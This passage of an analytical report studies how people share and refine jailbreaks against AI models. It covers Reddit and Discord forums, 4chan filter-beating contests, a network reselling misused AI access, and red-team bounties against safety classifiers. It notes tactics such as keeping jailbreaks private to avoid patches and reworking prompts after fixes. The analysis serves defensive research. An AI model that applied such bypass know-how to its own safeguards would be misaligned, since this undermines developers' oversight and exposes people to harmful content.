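The network was only slightly more accurate than the metadata, which included the gaps between reviews. Oak and Shafiq also reached 82 percent without using a network, although their comparison products were sold by Amazon itself and may have differed in other ways. The main argument for the network is that it should be harder to fake. A seller can ask for different wording or spread the reviews out over time, but finding reviewers who have never worked for another seller costs more. He and colleagues didn't test this against sellers who knew about the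 method. Three quarters of the reviewers in Oak and Shafiq's survey found the trade through targeted advertisements, so agents can enlarge the pool of reviewers by advertising.

The method can also work without a list of known offenders. He and colleagues sorted about 65,000 Home & Kitchen products into 20 groups according to their network and metadata. Two of the groups held 3.4 percent of the products but about 70 percent of those the trained program had classified as buyers of fake reviews. This is weaker evidence than the first test, because the program was also trained on the network.

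Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, identified 92.2 percent of a set of known recruited reviewers from public data alone. Of the 100 bursts of reviews their method ranked most suspicious, 87 were for products that researchers had independently seen in recruiting groups. In Amazon reviews from 2023, the method placed nearly 20 percent of five-star reviews within patterns that looked like coordinated recruitment, though some of those reviews may be by honest customers who happened to buy the same products.

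Refunds leave another trace, since a payment company could notice one account sending many strangers sums that match the prices of Amazon products. But the money moves outside Amazon, and neither He and colleagues nor Overgoor and colleagues used payment records, so it is unclear how much those records would add. Honest refunds or private sales might also look similar.

A company could collect a thousand imitation reviews from a thousand strangers before release and still be unable to test a detector that relies on links between accounts, because those accounts would have no links. The company would need testers who recruit from a common pool, reuse their accounts and promote several products over time.

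### Reviews written by AI

Language models have made convincing text much easier to produce. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked people to tell real product reviews from AI-written ones. The participants were right 50.8 percent of the time, and language models given the same task did no better. People were too suspicious of favorable reviews and especially poor at recognizing fake negative ones, while the models tended to accept most reviews as real.

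These machine-written reviews are also imitations, and they don't show how many Amazon reviews are written by AI. Earlier studies that Meng and colleagues discuss found that a specially trained detector could recognize generated reviews, but that detectors may fail on text from an unfamiliar model. Much the same problem arises when a detector is trained on crowdworkers' reviews and tested on Yelp reviews.

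Meng and colleagues warn that review sites are now vulnerable to automated fraud unless they can verify purchases. Verification stops someone from posting thousands of generated reviews without buying anything, but it does little against recruited customers, who do buy the product. In the data that He and colleagues gathered, 98 percent of the reviews Amazon later deleted were verified purchases, compared with 96 percent of those it kept. Writing was also never the main expense. A seller whose $25 product costs $15 to make spends about $19 per fake review, nearly all of it on the product, fees and taxes, which AI doesn't reduce.

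### The law and the brokers

In February 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against a seller of weight-loss supplements over fake reviews on Amazon. The FTC now has a rule specifically about reviews. Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) reports that the rule bans six practices and allows civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The FTC also acts against businesses outside online retail. In October 2026, a federal court halted the operations of Digital Forensics Corporation after the FTC accused it of making false promises to victims of sextortion and using deceptive reviews.

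In theory, the penalty is more than large enough to deter sellers. If a fake review for the same $25 product brings in five additional sales, the seller makes about $21 after paying for the review. A 1 in 2,600 chance of paying the maximum penalty would cancel that profit. But the FTC first has to find the sellers and make them pay. In their study, He and colleagues matched about 70 percent of the products to US trademark records, and 84 percent of the matched products belonged to sellers in China.

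Platforms have targeted the brokers instead. Oak and Shafiq found more than 100 recruiting groups on Facebook, and Facebook took most of them down after Amazon filed a lawsuit. But Oak and Shafiq describe closing such services through the courts as slow and painstaking, and agents can start new groups quickly.

He and colleagues would rather target the sellers. Banning them is risky because detectors make mistakes and a seller could buy fake reviews for a competitor's products to get the competitor banned. They suggest that Amazon push suspected products down in its search results, which would take away the extra sales that pay for the reviews.

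## Jailbreak-sharing forums: how a bypass spreads and improves

Unlike workers in the review trade, whom brokers recruit, supervise and pay, most members of jailbreak-sharing forums take no orders and earn nothing. They still divide the work to some extent. A few write or refine prompts, others collect and repackage them, and most only copy what they find.

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied jailbreak sharing over ChatGPT's first year, from December 2022 to December 2023. They gathered 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, six Discord chat servers and three prompt-sharing websites, and in two public datasets. Users had marked 1,405 of these as jailbreaks. The prompts were written for models that are long out of date, so the figures are now mainly useful as a history of how such communities work.

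### The persistent core and the occasional fringe

The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, of which 632, or about 79 percent, shared only one. But 28 accounts kept refining and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, posting about nine jailbreaks each. The most active account posted 36 on three Discord servers over 250 days. Its owner discussed strategy with other members and quickly moved on to newer models as they came out.

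On these figures, the 28 persistent accounts supplied roughly 18 percent of the jailbreaks and the one-time accounts 45 percent. These shares don't show who had the original ideas, because a one-time post may be new or a small change to a popular jailbreak. Shen and colleagues also counted accounts rather than people, so someone who opened a new account for every post would be counted as several one-time posters.

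Far more people read and copy jailbreaks than post them. The Reddit board r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members during the study, but the researchers found jailbreaks there from only 183 accounts. Other members could still help those who posted, because the comments were often about whether a prompt worked. A prompt's author could get free test results from strangers using their own accounts and requests.

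A recruited panel looks most like a forum's fringe. DEF CON's participants had 50-minute sessions, and even Anthropic's busiest crowdworkers worked alone for a flat fee. Neither exercise had an equivalent of the forum's core members, who come back for months, remember what failed and apply what they have learned to the next model.

Recruiting testers from the forums would have limited benefit. If a company picked 20 of the 803 accounts at random, it would get none of the 28 persistent ones about half the time. It could seek out one of those 28, but a persistent tester who signed a confidentiality agreement could no longer share drafts with the hundreds of people who try out each one.

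### From private servers to public websites

Shen and colleagues grouped the jailbreaks into 131 families, each made up of variations on much the same text. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine members. A small family typically came from two accounts, appeared in two places and lasted 42 days. On average, the eleven largest came from 24 accounts, appeared in seven places and lasted 208 days, about fifteen times as long as the longest red-teaming exercises in Feffer and colleagues' review.

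New jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord. The oldest family began on Reddit on January 8, 2023, and variations turned up on other boards and on Discord about a month later. Jailbreaks usually reached the websites last, after an average delay of 23 days.

Some delays were much longer, apparently on purpose. One family took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. In the Discord comments, the researchers found members asking others not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. A developer who watched only the public sites would have learned of that family three and a half months late. These requests also show that members face a conflict between sharing a jailbreak widely, which earns them attention, and keeping it working.

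From September 2023, the websites supplied more than three quarters of the new jailbreaks. Some users had begun to package a prompt with a model and offer them as a ready-made service, and the older forums helped promote these services. People who used one no longer had to understand the prompt or even see it.

Reddit has since closed its largest jailbreak board, r/ChatGPTJailbreak. The board had more than 229,000 members by December 2025, 17 times as many as in Shen's study, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). Reddit's notice cited a rule that usually covers interference with the normal use of the site. Kenya's The Star (2025) reported that WIRED had alerted Reddit to an exchange in which one user asked for a photo of a clothed woman to be altered to show her in a bikini, and another user did it. Many displaced members moved to Discord, so the ban may have made jailbreaks harder for newcomers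 to find and the remaining members harder for developers to watch.

### Popularity and effectiveness

Shen and colleagues tested whether the most widely shared jailbreaks work best. They tried 55 prompts from the eleven large families and 129 from the smaller ones on GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. They used 390 questions in 13 areas that OpenAI's rules restricted, and counted an attempt as a success if the model answered the question.

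A prompt's popularity only weakly predicted its effectiveness. The popular prompts succeeded 68.5 percent of the time and the little-known ones 64.4 percent. However, 27 percent of the popular prompts succeeded over 95 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent of the little-known ones.

Both averages also overstate the jailbreaks' power. Without any jailbreak, the model answered 41 percent of the questions, because it readily discussed restricted but fairly harmless subjects such as political campaigning and financial advice. On illegal activity, the popular prompts raised the rate from 5 percent to 52 percent.

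The researchers then repeated the test on later versions of the model:

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Popular prompts, average | Little-known prompts, average | Best popular prompt | Best little-known prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 68.5% | 64.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 67.1% | 61.4% | 99.7% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 10.3% | 16.2% | 47.7% | 86.7% |

OpenAI's June update made almost no difference. After the November update, a user who added one of the popular prompts was less likely to get an answer than one who asked without it. The new version refused even simple arithmetic when the request included one of the old prompts, and Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard. The little-known prompts remained slightly more effective, and three of them still worked more than 80 percent of the time. OpenAI may have concentrated on the best-known jailbreaks,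 which would justify the Discord members' wish for secrecy.

The repair was also fragile. When the researchers reworked the popular prompts, they typically needed fewer than ten tries to raise a prompt's success rate above its new, lower level. The highest rate rose from 47.7 to 85.7 percent. A patient forum member could have done the same, though the experiment doesn't show that any did.

There is less evidence that forum members' jailbreaks got better over time. The prompts grew longer during the year, with peaks in the months when OpenAI released updates, so members were evidently reacting to the updates. But longer prompts weren't significantly more successful, and the newest families of prompts weren't necessarily better than the old ones. Members may have had to keep improving their prompts just to keep up with changes to the model. Shen and colleagues did not test the persistent accounts'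 prompts separately from everyone else's, so it is also unclear whether the people behind those accounts were more skilled.

### Jailbreaks in 2025

In a similar search for *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) monitored Reddit, Discord, X, security forums and the code-sharing site GitHub from January to May 2025. They had 198 jailbreaks after removing near-duplicates. Of these, 43 percent came from Discord, 31 percent from Reddit, 18 percent from GitHub and 8 percent from the security forums.

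These figures show where the researchers found jailbreaks, not necessarily where they began. The study was a snapshot, and its example of a jailbreak spreading from one platform to another is hypothetical. The shares also depend on where the researchers looked. The three Reddit boards they list do not include r/ChatGPTJailbreak, so they may have undercounted jailbreaks on Reddit.

Gasmi and colleagues tried the jailbreaks in 71 variations on nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 2.0 percent of the attempts produced harmful content. The rate ranged from 0.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. The models refused outright in 53 percent of cases and gave ambiguous or only partly compliant answers in another 45 percent. Jailbreaks from Discord succeeded somewhat more often than the rest, at 2.8 percent.

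The low rate depends partly on the counting rule. A jailbreak that worked on a model in only one of its 71 variations would score 1.4 percent, but a forum member who knew which variation worked would have no reason to try the other 70. The counting rule is one reason the fall from Shen's 68.5 percent to 2 percent doesn't measure how much safer models became. The two teams also used different requests and definitions of success, and Shen's team tested prompts as people had posted them.

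Elsewhere in the paper, Gasmi and colleagues report success rates of 11 percent for the jailbreaks they rated low risk and 17 percent for those they rated moderate risk, which seems impossible if the overall rate was 2 percent. They don't explain the difference, but it may also come from how successes were counted. That analysis covers 22,152 tests, exactly one ninth of the experiment's 199,368 runs, so each test may combine the results from all nine models and count as a success if any of them failed. If each model failed 2 percent of the time, independently of the others, at least one would fail about 17 percent of the time.

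The researchers covered only public, English-language channels. No jailbreak they found scored above 47 on their 100-point risk scale, and they suggest that people keep the most dangerous ones private. That is plausible, given what Shen and colleagues saw on Discord. But the scores would be the same if no such jailbreaks existed, so they are not evidence that people are keeping any private.

### A contest on 4chan

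Some groups treat getting past safeguards as a game. In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across social media. Graphika, a company that analyzes online networks, traced them to a 4chan community, according to The New York Times' *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024). A thread there encouraged people to defeat the filters of image generators from OpenAI and Microsoft and share what they learned. Members complimented one another's images and asked for the prompts behind them, and one complained about a prompt that had only partly worked. The competitions took place daily for weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* (2024).

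The first sexual image of Taylor Swift appeared in the thread on January 6. Such images reached the messaging service Telegram 11 days later and X a day after that. One stayed on X for 17 hours and had more than 45 million views, according to *Taylor Swift deepfakes originated from AI challenge, report says* (The Star, Malaysia, 2024). Anyone watching the thread would have had 12 days' warning before such images reached X. It isn't certain which product made the images. OpenAI said its tools had not, while Microsoft said it was still investigating and had strengthened its safeguards.

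Cristina López G., then an analyst at Graphika, said that members saw new restrictions as "just another obstacle to 'defeat.'" If so, a fix that would discourage a fraudster by raising his costs might give these members a reason to continue. They wanted amusement and one another's approval more than money, and perhaps more than they wanted to harm Swift in particular, whom they targeted less often than many other women. Their motive helps predict what they will do next, but it does not make the images less harmful to the women shown in them.

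López G. (2026), in *Abusing Athletes*, found that 4chan users were still making similar images after the scandal, this time of women who competed in the 2026 Winter Olympics. By then, tighter restrictions on mainstream AI models had helped push these users toward models they could run on their own computers without moderation. The companies' safeguards had therefore had some effect, but the abuse continued.

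### Teachers and promoters

*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) examines the wider trade in AI-made sexual images of people who have not consented. It analyzes the text of 282,154 posts from 4chan threads devoted to such images, and of 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit boards about sexual AI content, all from June to November 2025. Many people in these threads use models that have no safeguards to defeat, so the threads are only partly comparable to a jailbreak forum. But newcomers to either have to find someone who will give them what they want or teach them how to get it.

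Medeiros and colleagues used a trained program to label each 4chan post by the roles people played in it, and a post could have several labels. In more than three quarters of the posts, people chatted about or reacted to what others had shared. People shared or supplied images in 29 percent. Only 1.3 percent came from "educators," who pass on guides and answer technical questions.

Educators may matter more than you would expect from their numbers, because asking for an image rarely worked. The researchers counted 17,702 requests for images and found only 62 that received a reply with an image. The true number is probably higher, since the program tended to miss labels, but people who wanted images still had a strong reason to learn to make their own.

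To study how people learned, Medeiros and colleagues followed the 391 users who posted under a name. Of the 172 who shared images, 71 had first appeared in another role, and 40 of those 71 had interacted with an educator before sharing any. This suggests that the teaching helped, but doesn't prove it. Anyone active enough to start making images would have had more chances to meet an educator, so these users need to be compared with equally active users who never started. Named users may also be unusual, since more than 95 percent of posts were anonymous. Among the named users, ten people wrote 66 percent of the posts, a core much like Shen's.

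Reddit's boards mostly served to advertise commercial apps that produce the images for a fee, which 4chan users tended to look down on. The researchers found 3,683 posts and comments that mentioned such apps, and two thirds of them included a referral link, which can earn the person who posts it free credits. The average promoter posted links only 2.4 times. The ten busiest promoters got very few replies, and none of them was among the ten whose posts drew the most replies. A large number of occasional members could spread the apps on Reddit without the persistent core of users that was important for teaching on 4chan.

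Each arrangement has a different weak point. In October 2025, the most frequently mentioned app changed its terms to let it cancel rewards and remove users' credits, and promotion of it quickly declined. Changing reward terms would not stop an unpaid educator. Moderators could remove the guides, but other members save copies, and in one exchange the researchers reproduce, an educator restores a lost guide for a newcomer.

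Enforcement on one site may also send people to another. In May 2025, Civitai, which hosts image-generating models, removed those that imitate real people. Mentions of tools and files in the 4chan threads rose briefly in July and August, and Medeiros and colleagues suggest that Civitai's users had moved there. However, their data begin in June, so the rise can't be compared with levels before the removal.

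The most experienced members seem especially likely to move out of public view. Users whom the researchers classed as veterans wrote 8 percent of the 4chan posts but 34 percent of those that mentioned a particular encrypted messaging app. Some said they used it to share material too extreme for the public threads or to reduce their legal risk. Anyone who studies only public posts may therefore badly underestimate what these members are doing.

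### Selling access to misused AI

A network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 went further than the website users who packaged jailbreaks in 2023. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, its members used leaked customer credentials to access accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's. They altered what the services could do, then sold access with detailed instructions for making harmful content, including sexual images of celebrities.

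The company divides the network into creators, who developed the tools, providers, who adapted and supplied them, and users, who made the images. Providers often offered several levels of service at different prices, and users needed money but very little skill. Banning the account behind an image would have punished the innocent customer who owned it rather than the user who made the image.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024, and a court allowed it to seize a website central to the operation. When the court made the filings public in January, members began speculating about who the defendants were and blaming one another. Some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and others wrote to the lawyers to inform on rivals. One person claimed in a message that a single service had more than 3,500 users, but had an obvious motive to exaggerate. In February 2025,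 Microsoft named four alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

Microsoft describes the action as a disruption and a powerful deterrent, but the company is the plaintiff and gives no figures for misuse before and after the seizure. The members' reaction does suggest that a paid network is vulnerable in ways a hobby forum isn't, because it needs a place to do business, a supply of accounts and some trust between people who could betray one another. A red team that only checked whether Microsoft's models refused harmful requests would have learned nothing about the leaked credentials or the people selling access to them.

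## Two AI safeguards before and after public access

Forums and paid networks mostly attack products already on the market, so their results can rarely be compared with the developer's earlier measurements. Anthropic has published unusually full records from before and after public access for two of its safeguards: the Constitutional Classifiers of 2025, now mainly of historical interest, and the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026.

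### The invited bounty

Constitutional Classifiers are safety classifiers that Anthropic trains on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. One checks the user's request, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a bug bounty in which outsiders attacked a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, chosen for their available time, experience and "demonstrated ethical judgment." About 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

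Participants had to find a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Anthropic explained to participants how the system was built, usually let them retry once after feedback, and offered up to $15,000 per report.

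None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six, but when Sharma and colleagues required full detail, none contained more than five. One report had seemed to succeed completely, but it depended on a fault in how Anthropic had installed the classifiers, so the researchers did not count it. Excluding it was reasonable in a study of classifiers, but an attacker would have had no reason to ignore the fault.

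Sharma and colleagues recognized that attackers can combine jailbreaks, so they also combined each person's reports. The most successful red teamer still had fully detailed answers to only six of the ten questions. But the researchers did not combine reports from different people. Even the most resistant question had a half-detailed answer in four reports, so the red teamers as a group had answered all ten. If they had shared their answers on a forum, every member could have had all ten without anyone finding a universal jailbreak.

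The pooled answers may have been less useful than their scores suggest. Many of the best-scoring reports earned points from the automated grader with long or loosely related answers. The group would also have had to start again for an eleventh question, whereas a universal jailbreak would probably have worked on it immediately.

Pooling also weakens an illustrative calculation in the paper. In it, an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a long scientific process, independently of the other steps, so one attacker would get detailed answers for every step of a ten-step process only 0.6 percent of the time. A group whose members fail at different steps would do better.

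### The open demonstration

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the results, which look quite different from those of the bounty:

| | Invited bounty | Open demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | About two months | One week |
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
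| Hours per participant | 26 | 11 |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Participants who answered all of them | 0 | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

The estimate of hours for the bounty is rough, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The 339 people counted in the demonstration had more than 300,000 chats with the model. That count probably leaves out people who failed the first question, since exactly 339 people passed it.

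Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline case, while the other two used methods that were not general enough to count. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

The tested system changed between the two exercises, so public access is not the only possible explanation. The prototype in the bounty refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, which would have made it unusable as a product. Anthropic then reworked the classifiers, and the new version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. The demonstration was also limited to chemical weapons, and its automated grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough.

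Anthropic thinks the grader made the demonstration easier than a real attack, because a real attacker could check an answer only by trying it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and fix any weaknesses it found.

Even without these differences, one universal jailbreak in the demonstration and none in the other exercise would be weak evidence. If the two exercises had been identical and their combined 8,420 hours had produced a single universal jailbreak, there would have been a 44 percent chance of it occurring in the demonstration.

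The automated tests of the improved classifiers are a closer comparison. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86 percent of the time against the model alone and 4.4 percent of the time with the classifiers. No single type of attack got the model to answer all ten test questions, and Sharma and colleagues took this as a sign that the classifiers also protected against universal jailbreaks. During a week of public access, users found a universal jailbreak. The researchers had warned that new kinds of attack would appear, and a developer's list of known attacks can't include them.

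The universal jailbreak came from a team of two, Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova. Anthropic doesn't report how many other participants worked in teams, so nobody can compare the success rates of teams and individuals to tell whether teamwork helped.

All four successes came on the last two of the seven days. If each had been equally likely to fall on any day, this would happen only about once in 150 times. Participants may have been passing hints to one another, but they may also have needed most of a week to work through the questions, or tried harder after Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day.

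### Fable 5's tests before release

Anthropic kept developing the method. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank HackerOne, which hosted the invited bounty, and government institutes in Britain and the United States for helping to red-team a successor. The cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5 follow the same approach.

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a program for defending important software. It released Fable 5 to everyone on June 9, 2026, with extra safeguards. A probe screens the model's internal activity, and a safety classifier examines whatever the probe flags. When they block a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead.

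Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the tests of these safeguards:

| Testers | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts in 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful questions, then some multistep attacks |
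| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one jailbreak, and five more seeking a universal one | One browser exploit and several simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | 20 hours | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5 percent of tasks |

None of these testers found a universal jailbreak. The automated attacker had completed 57 percent of the same tasks against Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards, so the new safeguards made a large difference. Another outside tester, which Anthropic does not name, tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5 and got no harmful answers.

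Participants in the public bounty spent their 1,000 hours attacking Opus 4.8, not Fable 5. The model was behind the same classifier as Fable 5 but a different version of the probe. Anthropic calls the two systems similar but not identical, and acknowledges that strict identity checks and a short schedule limited the number of attempts on Fable 5 itself. Reports of the launch emphasized the 1,000 hours. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, for example, put the number in a heading.

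Participants also worked under restrictions that customers would not face. They couldn't connect their own software directly to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after the safeguards blocked them. They averaged one attempt every 36 seconds, so many of the 100,000 attempts were probably quick variations on one another.

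In the 2025 demonstration, the public took about 3,700 hours to find a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, 1,000 hours of testing without finding one can't rule out a rate that low. In 1,000 hours, testers would miss a weakness that hard to find about 76 percent of the time.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made faster progress than the bounty hunters. Within hours, its specialists had a jailbreak that worked for single questions. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but not to complete long tasks reliably. The institute cautioned that these results were interim and that the time taken did not measure the safeguards' strength, because its staff had to adapt their methods to an unfamiliar kind of test. Still, the difference is consistent with skill varying widely among testers.

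Anthropic had said it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. It released Fable 5 while the institute was still working on its attack. The company disclosed this and described breaking the safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible. Anyone who had read the whole record would have expected someone to find partial bypasses soon after the launch.

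### Three days in June

Almost immediately, a person known online as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed the restrictions and obtained useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Pliny published screenshots. Pliny was already a known attacker, since Sharma and colleagues had cited one of Pliny's earlier jailbreaks as an example of a universal jailbreak.

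Anthropic replied that the posts did not demonstrate a jailbreak. In its view, Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not disabled the separate classifiers that guard against the worst harms. The company said some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, perhaps because Opus 4.8 had taken over, and the rest contained general information that was already public. It reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, said it already had eleven jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5, though it has an interest in advertising its collection.

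A report by researchers at Amazon had much greater consequences. They had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Kahn (2026) reported in *'Fix this code'* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the problem with the White House by phone. It was unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards or when it first told Anthropic.

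On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic complained that the order gave no details of the security concern and argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a product, no leading developer could release a new model.

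Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the suspension ended. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but raises more false alarms during routine programming. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. As Quartz (2026) reported, Anthropic also promised selected government agencies earlier access to future models and opened a new program for outsiders to report jailbreaks.

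The 99 percent figure applies to the technique Amazon reported. It doesn't measure how well the new classifier would work against people who change the technique. Changing a technique was enough to undo much of OpenAI's repair in 2023.

### What counted as a jailbreak

The number of jailbreaks found in those three days depends on how the term is defined. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unblock requests very unlikely to do harm, from narrow harmful ones and universal ones. It said on June 30 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and it classed those reported so far as minor. If a jailbreak is anything that gets past a safeguard, Amazon's finding qualifies, and Pliny's may too, because trained refusal is also a safeguard.

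Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a former Microsoft security expert, to review the Amazon report. Moussouris concluded that Fable 5 had done the ordinary work of defending software, and wrote, "That is not a guardrail bypass." About 100 security professionals, including Moussouris, signed an open letter asking the government to withdraw the controls. They argued that other available models could do much the same and that the order took a useful tool away from defenders.

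Anthropic's tests supported the comparison with other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight it tried on the exploit could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result and had chosen the outside reviewer, but the letter's signatories came from many companies. Moussouris had also warned that any attempt to stop the behavior would make the model worse for defenders. This was partly right, since Anthropic did block the technique but caused false alarms for programmers.

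The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* was more sympathetic to the government. Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous to give the public without safeguards. The newsletter argued that if people could easily bypass those safeguards, Fable 5 might pose the kind of national security risk that would lead a government to intervene with any other technology. This argument depends on how much a bypass unlocks. Amazon's technique apparently unlocked nothing that weaker models couldn't do, so it did not show that the public could reach Mythos 5's distinctive abilities. But the government had reason to ask whether somebody would soon find a broader bypass, and the test record, which included the UK institute's unfinished attack, could not rule that out.

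The government's response is also a poor measure of how serious the bypass was. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source suggested that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris, whom the administration regarded as a political opponent, may have contributed to the decision. The same bypass might have led to a different order if Anthropic had chosen another reviewer.

After the model returned, Anthropic published a more exact description of what the classifiers should block. They should always block work such as writing ransomware, and they should also block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. Searching for vulnerabilities that other models can already find is less risky, but the classifiers often block it as a precaution. They should allow simple bug fixes. Anthropic also proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks. If such definitions had been in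 place before the launch, Amazon, Anthropic and the government might still have disagreed about the risk, but they could have agreed more quickly on what the researchers had bypassed.

### A gap in testing, but little evidence about groups

Amazon's researchers found something that Anthropic's main tests were not designed to detect. Anthropic gave most testers plainly offensive tasks, such as developing ransomware or breaking into a target system, and judged the safeguards by whether testers could complete them. The Amazon finding was closer to the line between attack and defense. As with Tay, part of the problem was what the testers were assigned to do, and a larger panel with the same tasks might also have missed the finding.

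Both successful jailbreaks in the public bounty involved simpler tasks with legitimate uses, and ALICE, another outside tester, found that the safeguards blocked such borderline requests inconsistently. The tests had therefore pointed to the right area before the launch, but they did not predict that a bypass there would lead to a nationwide, and in practice worldwide, suspension.

Neither public finding provides much evidence about organized adversaries. Pliny is a known individual with a reputation for jailbreaks. The Amazon researchers worked for a Project Glasswing partner, so Anthropic could presumably have invited them to test the safeguards before the launch. They may have divided the work among themselves, but they reported the technique to the developer and the government, whereas forum members would have shared it with one another and tried to keep it working. No published description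 of either finding mentions a stock of user accounts, people improving one another's drafts, or anyone attacking again after the repair.

The three days before Fable 5's suspension were also too short to show how jailbreaks would spread through a forum. In the 2023 study of jailbreak sharing, this took weeks.

For the same reason, Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak by June 30 covers only three days of public use, plus whatever its invited experts did. Users may still have put a lot of effort into breaking the model in those three days. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If one in 10,000 of 100 million users had spent an hour trying to break it, they would have spent 10,000 hours in total, ten times as many as participants spent in the public bounty. Nobody outside the company knows how many users tried, so the absence of a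 universal jailbreak is mildly reassuring at best.

### The pause in November

Anthropic kept releasing models after Fable 5 returned. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated September 1, describes the same arrangement, with a safeguarded version for the public and a less restricted one under the Mythos name.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed in an essay that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced ones. He wrote that the pause would last until Anthropic could improve its misuse classifiers, because "they were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require." Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause was meant to ensure that safety and security measures kept up with the pace of development.

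The same essay announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, conflated it with the pause on general releases, which has no set length and will end when the classifiers are good enough.

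In June, Anthropic relied on releasing a model with strong but imperfect safeguards, watching for attacks and repairing weaknesses quickly. That approach becomes riskier as models improve, even if bypasses don't become more common, because each bypass gives an attacker access to a more capable system until the developer fixes the weakness. When Amodei explained the pause, he did not say what tests the improved classifiers would have to pass or whether the people attacking them would be allowed to work together.

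## Recruiting testers who work as a group

Test organizers decide whether testers may work together. So far, they have done much more to increase the number of testers than to let them cooperate.

### Open competitions

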